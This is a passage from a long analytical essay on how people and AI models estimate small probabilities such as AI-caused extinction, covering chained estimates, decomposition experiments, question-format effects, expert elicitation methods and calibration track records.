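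A chain follows one route to disaster, so it matters whether people notice the routes it leaves out. The classic test used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to show how a system can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of starting failures to "all other problems".

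Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so based on the first group's answers, that category's share should have risen to about 47%. It rose only to 14%, so people had made about a sixth of the needed increase. Professional mechanics also missed much of what the researchers had removed.

Carlsmith was in a similar position when he added a percentage point or two for routes outside his six premises. The experiment suggests that such corrections tend to be too small. It can't show by how much in his case, because the causes of a car not starting are well known, whereas there is no complete list of routes to an AI catastrophe.

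Tversky and Koehler built a general theory on findings like this one in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

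s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description of an event, by listing the cases it covers, usually brings more evidence to mind and so makes the event seem more likely. In one study, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their figures added up to 73%.

The noise model also produces this effect. Noise raises each separate judgement of an unlikely event by about d, so replacing one judgement with three adds an extra 2d to the total, or 10 percentage points if d is 5%. Whatever causes the effect, its direction depends on which outcome someone unpacks. Listing six different routes to catastrophe should raise its judged probability, while listing six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe may lower it, because each condition also suggests a way for things to go well.

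### Dividing money among risks that multiply

People also have trouble with products when they know all the probabilities. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths put 2,072 Americans in charge of an imaginary $100 million. Each saw three independent disasters, with the chance of each one happening and how much the full budget would change that chance. The aim was to avoid all three. If sᵢ is the chance of surviving disaster i with no spending, vᵢ the share of the budget spent on it and aᵢ the gain from spending everything on it, the chance of surviving all of them is

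(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

When probabilities are multiplied, the effect of raising one of them depends on its proportional increase. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40% = 3.6%, whereas raising the second to 80% makes it 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The five-point increase has the larger effect because it more than doubles the first probability, while the forty-point increase only doubles the second.

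Participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly favoured disasters where money could help more, but gave too little to the ones they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the participants' choices and to the best possible allocations. In the first experiment, participants gave about a quarter of the optimal weight to the chance of surviving a disaster, and about four-fifths of the optimal weight to how much spending could help.

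Two other ways of presenting the problem did not help. One stated the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. This seems mainly to have confused people, since 59% failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions. Those who passed did no better than before.

The participants were members of the public dividing money, so the result is only weak evidence of how researchers estimate probabilities. But it suggests that people reading a chain may overlook how much more a ten-point change matters on a 40% link than on a 95% one.

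### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, judging them separately and recombining the answers. The usual argument for it is that people know more about the parts than about the whole, but each judgment adds its own error.

The error model of Ravinder and colleagues compares these by asking how far splitting changes the random error of an estimate. The same comparison is easy to make for Carlsmith's chain with the 1 − p weights from the previous section. Give all six links, and also a direct estimate of the whole, random errors of the same typical size s in log-odds. If the link errors are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of the chain's total is

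s × √(0.35² + 0.20² + 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.60² + 0.05²) = 1.00 × s

A direct estimate of 5.1% has a typical error of 0.95 × s. On these assumptions, splitting the question into six makes almost no difference to random error, so any benefit has to come from links that are easier to judge than the whole. If the link errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chain's typical error rises to 1.68 × s. The forecaster would then have to judge each link with little more than half the noise of a direct estimate for the two methods to have the same typical error.

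The weighted-average method in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* made business students' answers more accurate, more consistent between sittings, and less extreme. A weighted average always lies between the numbers that go into it, but multiplying a chain of probabilities tends to produce more extreme answers because the product can't be higher than the smallest of them.

Studies in which people estimate quantities give better evidence about multiplication. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 volunteers ten problems, such as estimating how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some volunteers guessed the answer directly, and others guessed several components and then combined them. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was. These four problems show how much the results varied.

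| Quantity | Typical error, direct guess | Typical error, split guess |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 times | 6.9 times |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 times | 47 times |

Splitting improved five of the six answers above three million and worsened three of the four below about four thousand, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question helps when the quantity is extreme and people are very unsure of it. The parts should also be easier to judge than the whole, and their errors shouldn't go in the same direction. In the immigration problem the parts weren't easier to judge, since the volunteers disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

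The risk of extinction is extreme and uncertain. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to behave like very large ones, and give the yearly chance of dying from botulism as an example, but they did not test any very small numbers. The condition about errors is harder for a chain like Carlsmith's to meet, because one person with one general outlook supplies all six answers.

*Divide and conquer?* (1993) found less benefit from splitting. Participants gave ranges of likely values for quantities from an almanac, either directly or by estimating components. Splitting had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whether the experimenters or the participants chose the components. However, direct answers tended to be too low, and split answers too high. Most people worry that multiplying probabilities will instead make the answer too low. The result may not carry over to chains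 of probabilities, because the components of a quantity can be larger than one and probabilities cannot.

### Trials with AI forecasters

None of the experiments so far had people forecast a yes-or-no event by multiplying conditional probabilities, as a chained estimate requires. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) looked for such a test and thought the evidence "quite weak". A 2006 survey of forecasting research, which niplav quotes, found only a few studies that compared split forecasts with those of a control group. Most of the successes it lists involved separating a time series into parts such as trend and seasonal variation.

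niplav then ran a test with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One prompt asked for a probability and nothing else. The other asked the model to list the conditions that would all have to hold, give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Multiplying scored −0.206 and direct answers −0.439.

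niplav had given a 75% chance to the opposite result. But the comparison favours splitting, because a model that may write only a number has no room to reason, and a model that lists conditions does. niplav suspects that multiplication still pushes the answers too low and that the extra thinking outweighs this. A fairer control would let the model reason freely without telling it to split the question, and niplav thought this would probably do better than multiplying.

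*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, January 2026) reports a larger trial, which used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court rulings and trade figures. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five informative sub-questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question using all this material.

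They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score was 0.132 with sub-questions and 0.141 without them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their questions at random, the version with sub-questions scored better 94.4% of the time, so the gain is probably real, though small.

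It also isn't evidence for multiplying, because Gemini read the sub-forecasts as background and could use them in any way. The sub-questions brought extra research too, most of it done two days after the original, so some of the gain could have come from more effort or fresher news.

The gain from sub-questions seems to have come from better-calibrated probabilities, not from any improvement in picking out which events would happen. Calibration error, one of the score's two parts, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The other part, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

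Carlsmith's question is harder than any of these in ways that matter for the result. Most of the laboratory combinations had only two or three parts, and the experimenters could look up or calculate the answers. The AI trials had to use events that resolved within months. In the full set from which Bosse and colleagues drew their sample, 29% of the events happened, which is far above 5%.

A direct test on rare events would need many questions. If researchers gathered 100 chains that each multiplied to 5%, and those estimates were accurate, about five of the events would happen, but chance could easily make it two or nine. It would therefore be hard to show that the estimates were too high or too low by a factor of two, and the test would take decades if the questions were about events as far ahead as those in Carlsmith's.

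We can check a forecaster's consistency without knowing outcomes by comparing their direct answer to a question with the answer implied by their estimates for its parts. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) did this with seven AI models in October 2026. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, it gave the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the claim given each cause. Potash averaged the claim's probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probability of that cause, and measured the gap between the result and the direct answer in log-odds.

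The average gap ranged from 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. (Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.) Some of the claims were conjunctions, true only if several smaller claims were all true. When the evidence for these was described only in words, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct estimates were higher than its estimates for the parts implied, as people's usually are. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct estimates were lower, so not every forecaster overestimates the probability of conjunctions.

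Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the one built from parts went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. When Gemini's two answers disagreed badly, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. Human forecasters can also give a total that differs from the product of their own links, and they can't tell from the size of the gap which number to change.

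## Experiments on how the question is asked

The probability people give also depends on how they are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked the same group of people about human extinction in two ways and got typical answers that differed by a factor of 750,000. That difference is far larger than the half-unit shift in log-odds that moved Carlsmith's total between 1.5% and 13%.

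### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters. The graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, answered some of the tournament's questions. When asked for percentages, they gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100.

In a follow-up, the institute showed ten events with known probabilities to people from the same sample. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

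| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both answers fell by more than 13 units of log-odds. The ratio of the AI median to the overall median changed much less, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second.

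The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. A later variation suggests that the examples did. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that when the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Both medians in the table are also close to the 1-in-10-million example. But Karger notes that someone who picks the lowest number listed may only mean that the risk is very low.

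Research on weather forecasts also gives some reason to doubt that the format explains the whole effect. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which reading a forecast as a frequency or as a probability made little difference. It mattered more how well the presentation matched the decision people had to make. Those people were reading probabilities, though, whereas the graduates had to produce them. A cleaner test would use four groups, including one that answered in percent after seeing rare events and one that answered "1 in X" after seeing only common ones.

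The second set of answers isn't necessarily more accurate, because its median of 1 in 15 million is strange too. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the average American's chance of dying in a flood in a single year is about 1 in 8 million. The median answer therefore implies that the end of humanity by 2100 is about half as likely as the average American dying in a flood this year. titotal concludes that at least one set of answers, and possibly both, must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

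The percentages seem repeatable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate study of 395 Americans, found median estimates of extinction risk of 1% over 50 years, 5% over 100 and 20% over 500. The last two figures are roughly consistent, since a steady risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. But if the percentage format pushes everyone's answers up, it will do so in every survey that uses it, so agreement between such surveys is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

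### Whether experts are less affected

The public's original median answers fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' median extinction risk was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for the public and 3% for experts. Anyone who trusts the tournament's percentages therefore has to explain why they wouldn't also fall sharply if the question were asked differently.

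A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, offered an explanation in the discussion below the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the question was less able to influence them, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public. The staff member admitted that the size of the public's shift had surprised the team.

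The reader who had raised the issue agreed that the effect would be smaller for superforecasters and experts than for the public, but replied that we still don't know how much smaller. Superforecasters' answers could fall by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, and both groups would still be far less affected than the public. On those invented figures, superforecasters would put extinction by AI at about 1 in 260,000 and experts at about 1 in 330,000. The disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear, and both estimates would be far lower than they were in 2022.

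I lean towards the reader's side here, because fluency with ordinary probabilities may not extend to very small ones.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that would resolve quickly. A good record on such questions is little evidence of whether someone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. Karger said that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. The size of the effect among them is therefore still a guess.

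### Anchors and helpful examples

titotal explains the gap by anchoring and argues that it could work in both directions. "1 in X" calls to mind lotteries and lightning, so it may drag answers down. Percentages in everyday life nearly always lie between 1 and 100, so they may hold answers up. Hardly anyone has practice in writing 0.00001%.

Karger gives an example of how high a percentage can be even when the speaker means it as low. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan answered as an optimist and, in Karger's paraphrase, said about 15%.

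Unlike the spin of a wheel, an example can also teach people something. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would be from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the example improved the answer, though Karger cautioned that one guess proves very little.

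This suggests that researchers can study the problem by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as lightning strikes, and seeing which question formats produce the most accurate answers. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, which had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Early results suggested that some formats gave more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't yet know whether that would hold up. Even a clear result would leave open whether the same formats work best for extinction by AI, which has no base rate.

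In the previous section's unpacking experiments, people raised their estimates when they saw an event's component cases. But people who learn the small probability of each case may lower their estimate of the total, which is known as the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. A few extreme answers can't explain the extinction survey's result, because the median could shift that far only if a large part of the sample answered differently.

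### Even splits and the 5% habit

Partition dependence is the tendency for answers to drift towards an even split over whatever options the question brings to mind. The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. They asked others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. The first group's typical answer was about twice as high.

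A simple model treats the answer as a mixture of the person's belief and an even split:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

where n is the number of options and w is the weight on the even split. Suppose someone believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance and w is 10%. If the question offers only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the answer is 6.8%. If catastrophe is one of ten listed outcomes, the answer is 2.8%. The person believes the same thing in both cases.

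Each link in a chain like Carlsmith's is a yes-or-no question, so partition dependence pulls each estimate towards 50%. With w at 10%, the formula is identical to the noisy-memory rule with a misreading rate of 5%. Partition dependence therefore also distorts a direct estimate of a small risk much more than it distorts Carlsmith's chain.

titotal's humility bias can also favour a particular number. The imaginary Ed, who gave a Yellowstone eruption 5%, was in effect assuming that anything he knew little about had at least a 1-in-20 chance of happening. titotal finds a real case in a forum post about technology for deflecting asteroids. The post argued that the technology makes us safer only if the chance of someone using it to steer an asteroid into Earth this century is below 1 in 10,000, and called that much confidence excessive. titotal replies that very few people want to kill everyone,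 that such a plot would need dozens or hundreds of them, and that hitting a planet is harder than missing it.

The modest view has some merit. If the argument for safety has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total risk is at least 0.1%. But this reasoning needs a figure for the risk if the argument fails, and we can't get one from ignorance alone. titotal's reply is also an informal chain, so its steps may not be independent. For example, a group capable of recruiting hundreds of people to such a plot would presumably include some who could aim.

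### When researchers expect human-level AI

Wording affects specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first large survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran. Some questions fixed the probability and asked for a year, such as the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of having happened. Others fixed the year and asked for the probability. The two versions are logically equivalent apart from sampling different points, so a consistent person's answers would lie on the same curve. But the framing changed the researchers' answers to every prediction question, as it had in pilot studies, and fixing the year generally led to later dates. The team averaged the two versions to account for this.

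The definition of the event mattered even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance within roughly 120 years. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The gap may have arisen because researchers answering the occupation version were first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

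AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The dates moved earlier, to 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, but they were still 69 years apart. AI has advanced so much since then that neither date is much use as a forecast. The gap remains good evidence that people with technical training can give incompatible answers to nearly the same question.

The 2023 survey also used more than one wording of its question about catastrophe. One group of researchers gave a median of 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. The same effect could inflate the estimates in a chain, since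 each step describes part of a causal story.

A more recent survey of researchers and the public, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), again gave each person either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. The fixed-date instructions explained what 0%, 50%, 100%, "more than 50%" and "less than 50%" meant, but included no example of a small probability to guide someone who thought the event had a 1-in-10,000 chance.

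Asking for values at fixed probabilities may be better when the answer is a quantity. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as an exchange rate, a few months ahead at most. In one format, people divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, the probabilities were fixed, and people gave the values they thought had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not being exceeded. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with ranges, so the fixed-probability format was better for identifying who forecasts well. But some people misunderstood it and gave lower values for higher probabilities. It also can't be applied directly to a yes-or-no link in a chain, which has no range of values to ask about.

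### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Several formal procedures are meant to limit these effects by controlling how experts answer and what they see of one another's answers. The oldest is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends experts a question, and each answers alone. The coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their figures. After two or more rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median or average. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the first round provides a record of what each expert thought before seeing anyone else's number.

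The evidence for Delphi is fairly good by the standards of this field. In a review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. But many of the participants were students, and the questions had checkable answers.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes how to ask experts about a single event in a probabilistic version of Delphi. Experts can sometimes imagine a large number of similar situations and judge the proportion in which the event would happen. Each expert gives a range for this proportion, and the average over that uncertainty becomes the event's probability. For many one-off events, experts can't imagine a suitable set of similar situations, so the coordinator has to ask for the probability directly. Most links in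 an extinction chain are of this kind, so the coordinator would have to ask the same sort of question that produced such unstable answers in the public survey.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question alone and give a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. They then see the group's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and resolve differences in how they interpreted the question. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, without having to agree with the others, and the facilitator averages these second estimates. A study of cyber-attacks has applied the method to AI risk.

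IDEA's developers tested it on geopolitical forecasts and on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and found that second estimates tended to be better than first ones. The evidence is weaker for asking about the range first, which is meant to stop people from fixing on one number by making them think about both extremes. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found no significant overall benefit in eight of nine tests, and the order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges. The discussion and the averaging probably account for more of the improvement.

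SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, comes from the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The organisers prepare a dossier of evidence and train the experts in judging probabilities. Each expert privately gives plausible limits for a quantity, then a middle value and quartiles, which together divide the range into four parts that seem equally likely. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group. The experts then discuss them and agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator describes some of that curve's implications so that the experts can correct it.

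Support for SHELF comes mostly from the psychology behind its steps. Direct tests of its accuracy are scarce, partly because people use it where the truth will not be known for years. SHELF also leaves the choice of scale to the organisers. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that a log-odds scale often suits the statistics better, while doctors may find differences in probability easier to judge.

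All three methods can reduce noise and expose misunderstandings, but they are less able to remove an error that the question's format causes in everyone's answers. If every expert on a panel answers in percent, for example, discussion is unlikely to reveal an error caused by using percentages. A coordinator could instead ask half the panel for "1 in X" and show everyone both sets of answers before the second round. Another easy precaution is to ask for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, say, or between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and narrow it down afterwards.

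### A format effect on one link

Disempowerment is one of Carlsmith's two lowest links, both of which are 40%. The table assumes that asking for "1 in X" would change his answer for this link and leave the other five the same. In the public survey, the answer for extinction by AI fell by 13.3 units of log-odds when people were asked this way. The table applies different fractions of that shift to disempowerment.

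| Share of the public's shift | Disempowerment link | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5.1% |
| A tenth | 15% | 1.9% |
| A quarter | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| All of it | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 7 million |

If a single link shifted by a tenth as much as the public's estimates did, the total would fall by nearly two-thirds. The lower rows are implausible as predictions about Carlsmith. People use percentages like 40% every day, and "2 in 5" is just as easy to write, so the format should matter far less there than at 1 in a million. This is an advantage of chains, because they replace one question about a tiny probability with several about moderate ones.

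The advantage depends on the risk not being tiny. Someone who never gives a link less than 10% can't get a six-link total below 1 in a million, even if they believe the catastrophe is less likely than that. To reach the public's figure of 1 in 30 million, they would have to average about 6% per link.

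## Track records of experts and forecasters

Experiments can establish that a bias exists, but they show little about how large it is among people who estimate risks for a living. Researchers can measure the size of the bias by comparing these people's past judgements with what turned out to be true. Most experts are poorly calibrated, while the best forecasters do well on questions that resolve quickly.

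### Measuring calibration

For yes-or-no questions, researchers measure calibration by comparing each level of stated probability with how often the events happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and answers 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will be wet. Forecasters get better Brier scores for being calibrated and also for giving higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

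The Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the superforecasters, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters in the middle of the field did about as well as a perfectly calibrated person who was always 80% sure, who would have a Brier score of 0.16. The best superforecasters came close to the score of one who was always 93% sure, about 0.07. (AI Impacts uses a version of the score that is twice as large.) The project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

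Very small probabilities hardly affect this record, though. When an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.001% have Brier scores that differ by only 0.0001.

When the answer is a quantity, experts usually give a range and a median. A 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the truth should fall below it one time in twenty and above it one time in twenty. The median is the value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below.

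### How experts' ranges perform

The mathematician Roger Cooke has been developing tests of such ranges since the 1980s, and these tests have been used on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes. Panel members answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly on the calibration questions by chance, so a low value indicates poor calibration.

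Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 5%, compared with the roughly one in twenty expected if all of them had been well calibrated.

A failing score on this test doesn't correspond to an exact miss rate, because the test also counts how often the true answer falls above or below the expert's median. An expert whose ranges contain every true answer can still fail by setting the medians too low. With 14 questions, about the average in Cooke's panels, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer once or twice. By the usual approximation for this test, an expert whose answers are otherwise evenly balanced fails after six misses, which means the ranges contained only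 57% of the true answers. If the true answer was above the range in every miss, four misses are enough to fail, and the ranges contained 71%.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Cooke's method, the Classical Model, gives more influence to experts who do well on the calibration questions. An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × informativeness

where informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving their width. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy varies far more than informativeness, so an expert can't earn much weight by giving narrow ranges that keep missing.

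The organisers then combine the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges is simpler but can give absurd results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. A combined distribution keeps both possibilities and spreads the probability between 0 and 11.

Averaging experts' medians has a similar problem. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with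 weights based on performance.

These gains could come from choosing the weights and testing them on the same questions. To check this, Cooke and colleagues set weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They did so because they gave narrower ranges, although the equally weighted combinations were slightly better calibrated.

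The researchers also tested whether the best experts were just lucky. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which removes any lasting differences in skill. If the experts had been equally skilled, the original panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

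Experts' weights can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven went from no weight to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers used. Applying the method to extinction raises a more basic problem, because the calibration questions must call on the same skill as judging extinction risk. An AI researcher who does well on questions about next year's test scores may not be good at judging whether humanity could recover from a trillion dollars of damage.

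### Fat-tailed errors

A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Averages of fat-tailed errors can keep jumping as new data arrive, because a single enormous error can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found this pattern in 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value:

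error = |forecast − true value| / true value

On this measure, he reports an average error of about 1,472 for the medians averaged across experts in the earlier 49 studies, compared with 3.8 for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 for performance-weighted ones. The typical error differed by a factor of only about 1.5, so nearly all of this gap comes from a few forecasts with very large errors.

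Part of the result comes from the measure itself, which can penalize overestimates much more than underestimates and so favors guessing low. An estimate of zero always has an error of 1, but an estimate that is too high can have an error of any size. If the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, an estimate of 1% has an error of 9,999, while an estimate of zero has an error of 1.

Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, avoid relying on this measure by looking at how far individuals depart from the consensus. They used 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, and found fat tails throughout, whatever the level of expertise. They fitted a family of curves in which the probability of an error of size x is proportional to

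e^(−|x/a|^β)

where a sets the width and β, the shape parameter, sets how quickly the tails thin out. A β of 2 gives the bell curve, and lower values give fatter tails. Most of their estimates of β were between 0.9 and 1.6.

At a β of 1, about one error in 70 is more than three standard deviations from the centre and one in 290 is more than four, compared with one in 370 and one in 16,000 on the bell curve. The 90% ranges calculated earlier for a chain hardly change, because 90% of errors fall within about 1.63 standard deviations of the centre at a β of 1 and 1.645 on the bell curve. But a 99% range widens from 2.6 standard deviations either side of the centre to 3.3. Fat tails therefore matter most for judging whether an estimate could be very wrong.

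Adding experts to a panel does not always improve its forecasts. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), adding experts made pooled point forecasts worse, because each extra person brings another chance of an extreme outlier. Larger panels were better calibrated when experts gave full probability distributions. Surveys of extinction risk almost always ask for a single number rather than a distribution.

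### How far experts err together

Experts on a panel have similar training and read the same papers, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. For every answer, Cooke recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell, such as the 20th or the 95th. The average correlation in these percentiles between two experts on the same panel was 0.39. Experts tended to place their medians too high or too low together, but they were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value.

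If experts' errors are typically the same size and have a correlation of 0.39 with one another, the average of ten experts' estimates has a typical error 67% as large as a single expert's. Averaging infinitely many experts would lower that only to 62%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Agreement among experts is an unreliable sign of accuracy. On panels that were well calibrated overall, experts who agreed with their colleagues about which ranges contained the true value tended to be more accurate, but on poorly calibrated panels they tended to be less accurate.

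A chained estimate depends more on how one person's errors correlate across questions. In the same data, the average correlation between questions was only 0.06, so an expert who was too low on one question, relative to colleagues, was barely more likely to be too low on the next. In a six-link chain, a correlation of 0.06 would increase the variance by a tolerable 30%.

I doubt that this reassuring number applies to extinction. Cooke's questions were about quantities like bacteria counts, where a general outlook on life gives no reason to guess consistently high or low, whereas Carlsmith's links all lead towards the same disaster. Questions about different disasters are more like Carlsmith's links, and in the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

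### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. It wanted to find out whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-range questions tended to hold particular views about long-range ones. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours a week over three or four months. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, and experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments in the later stages.

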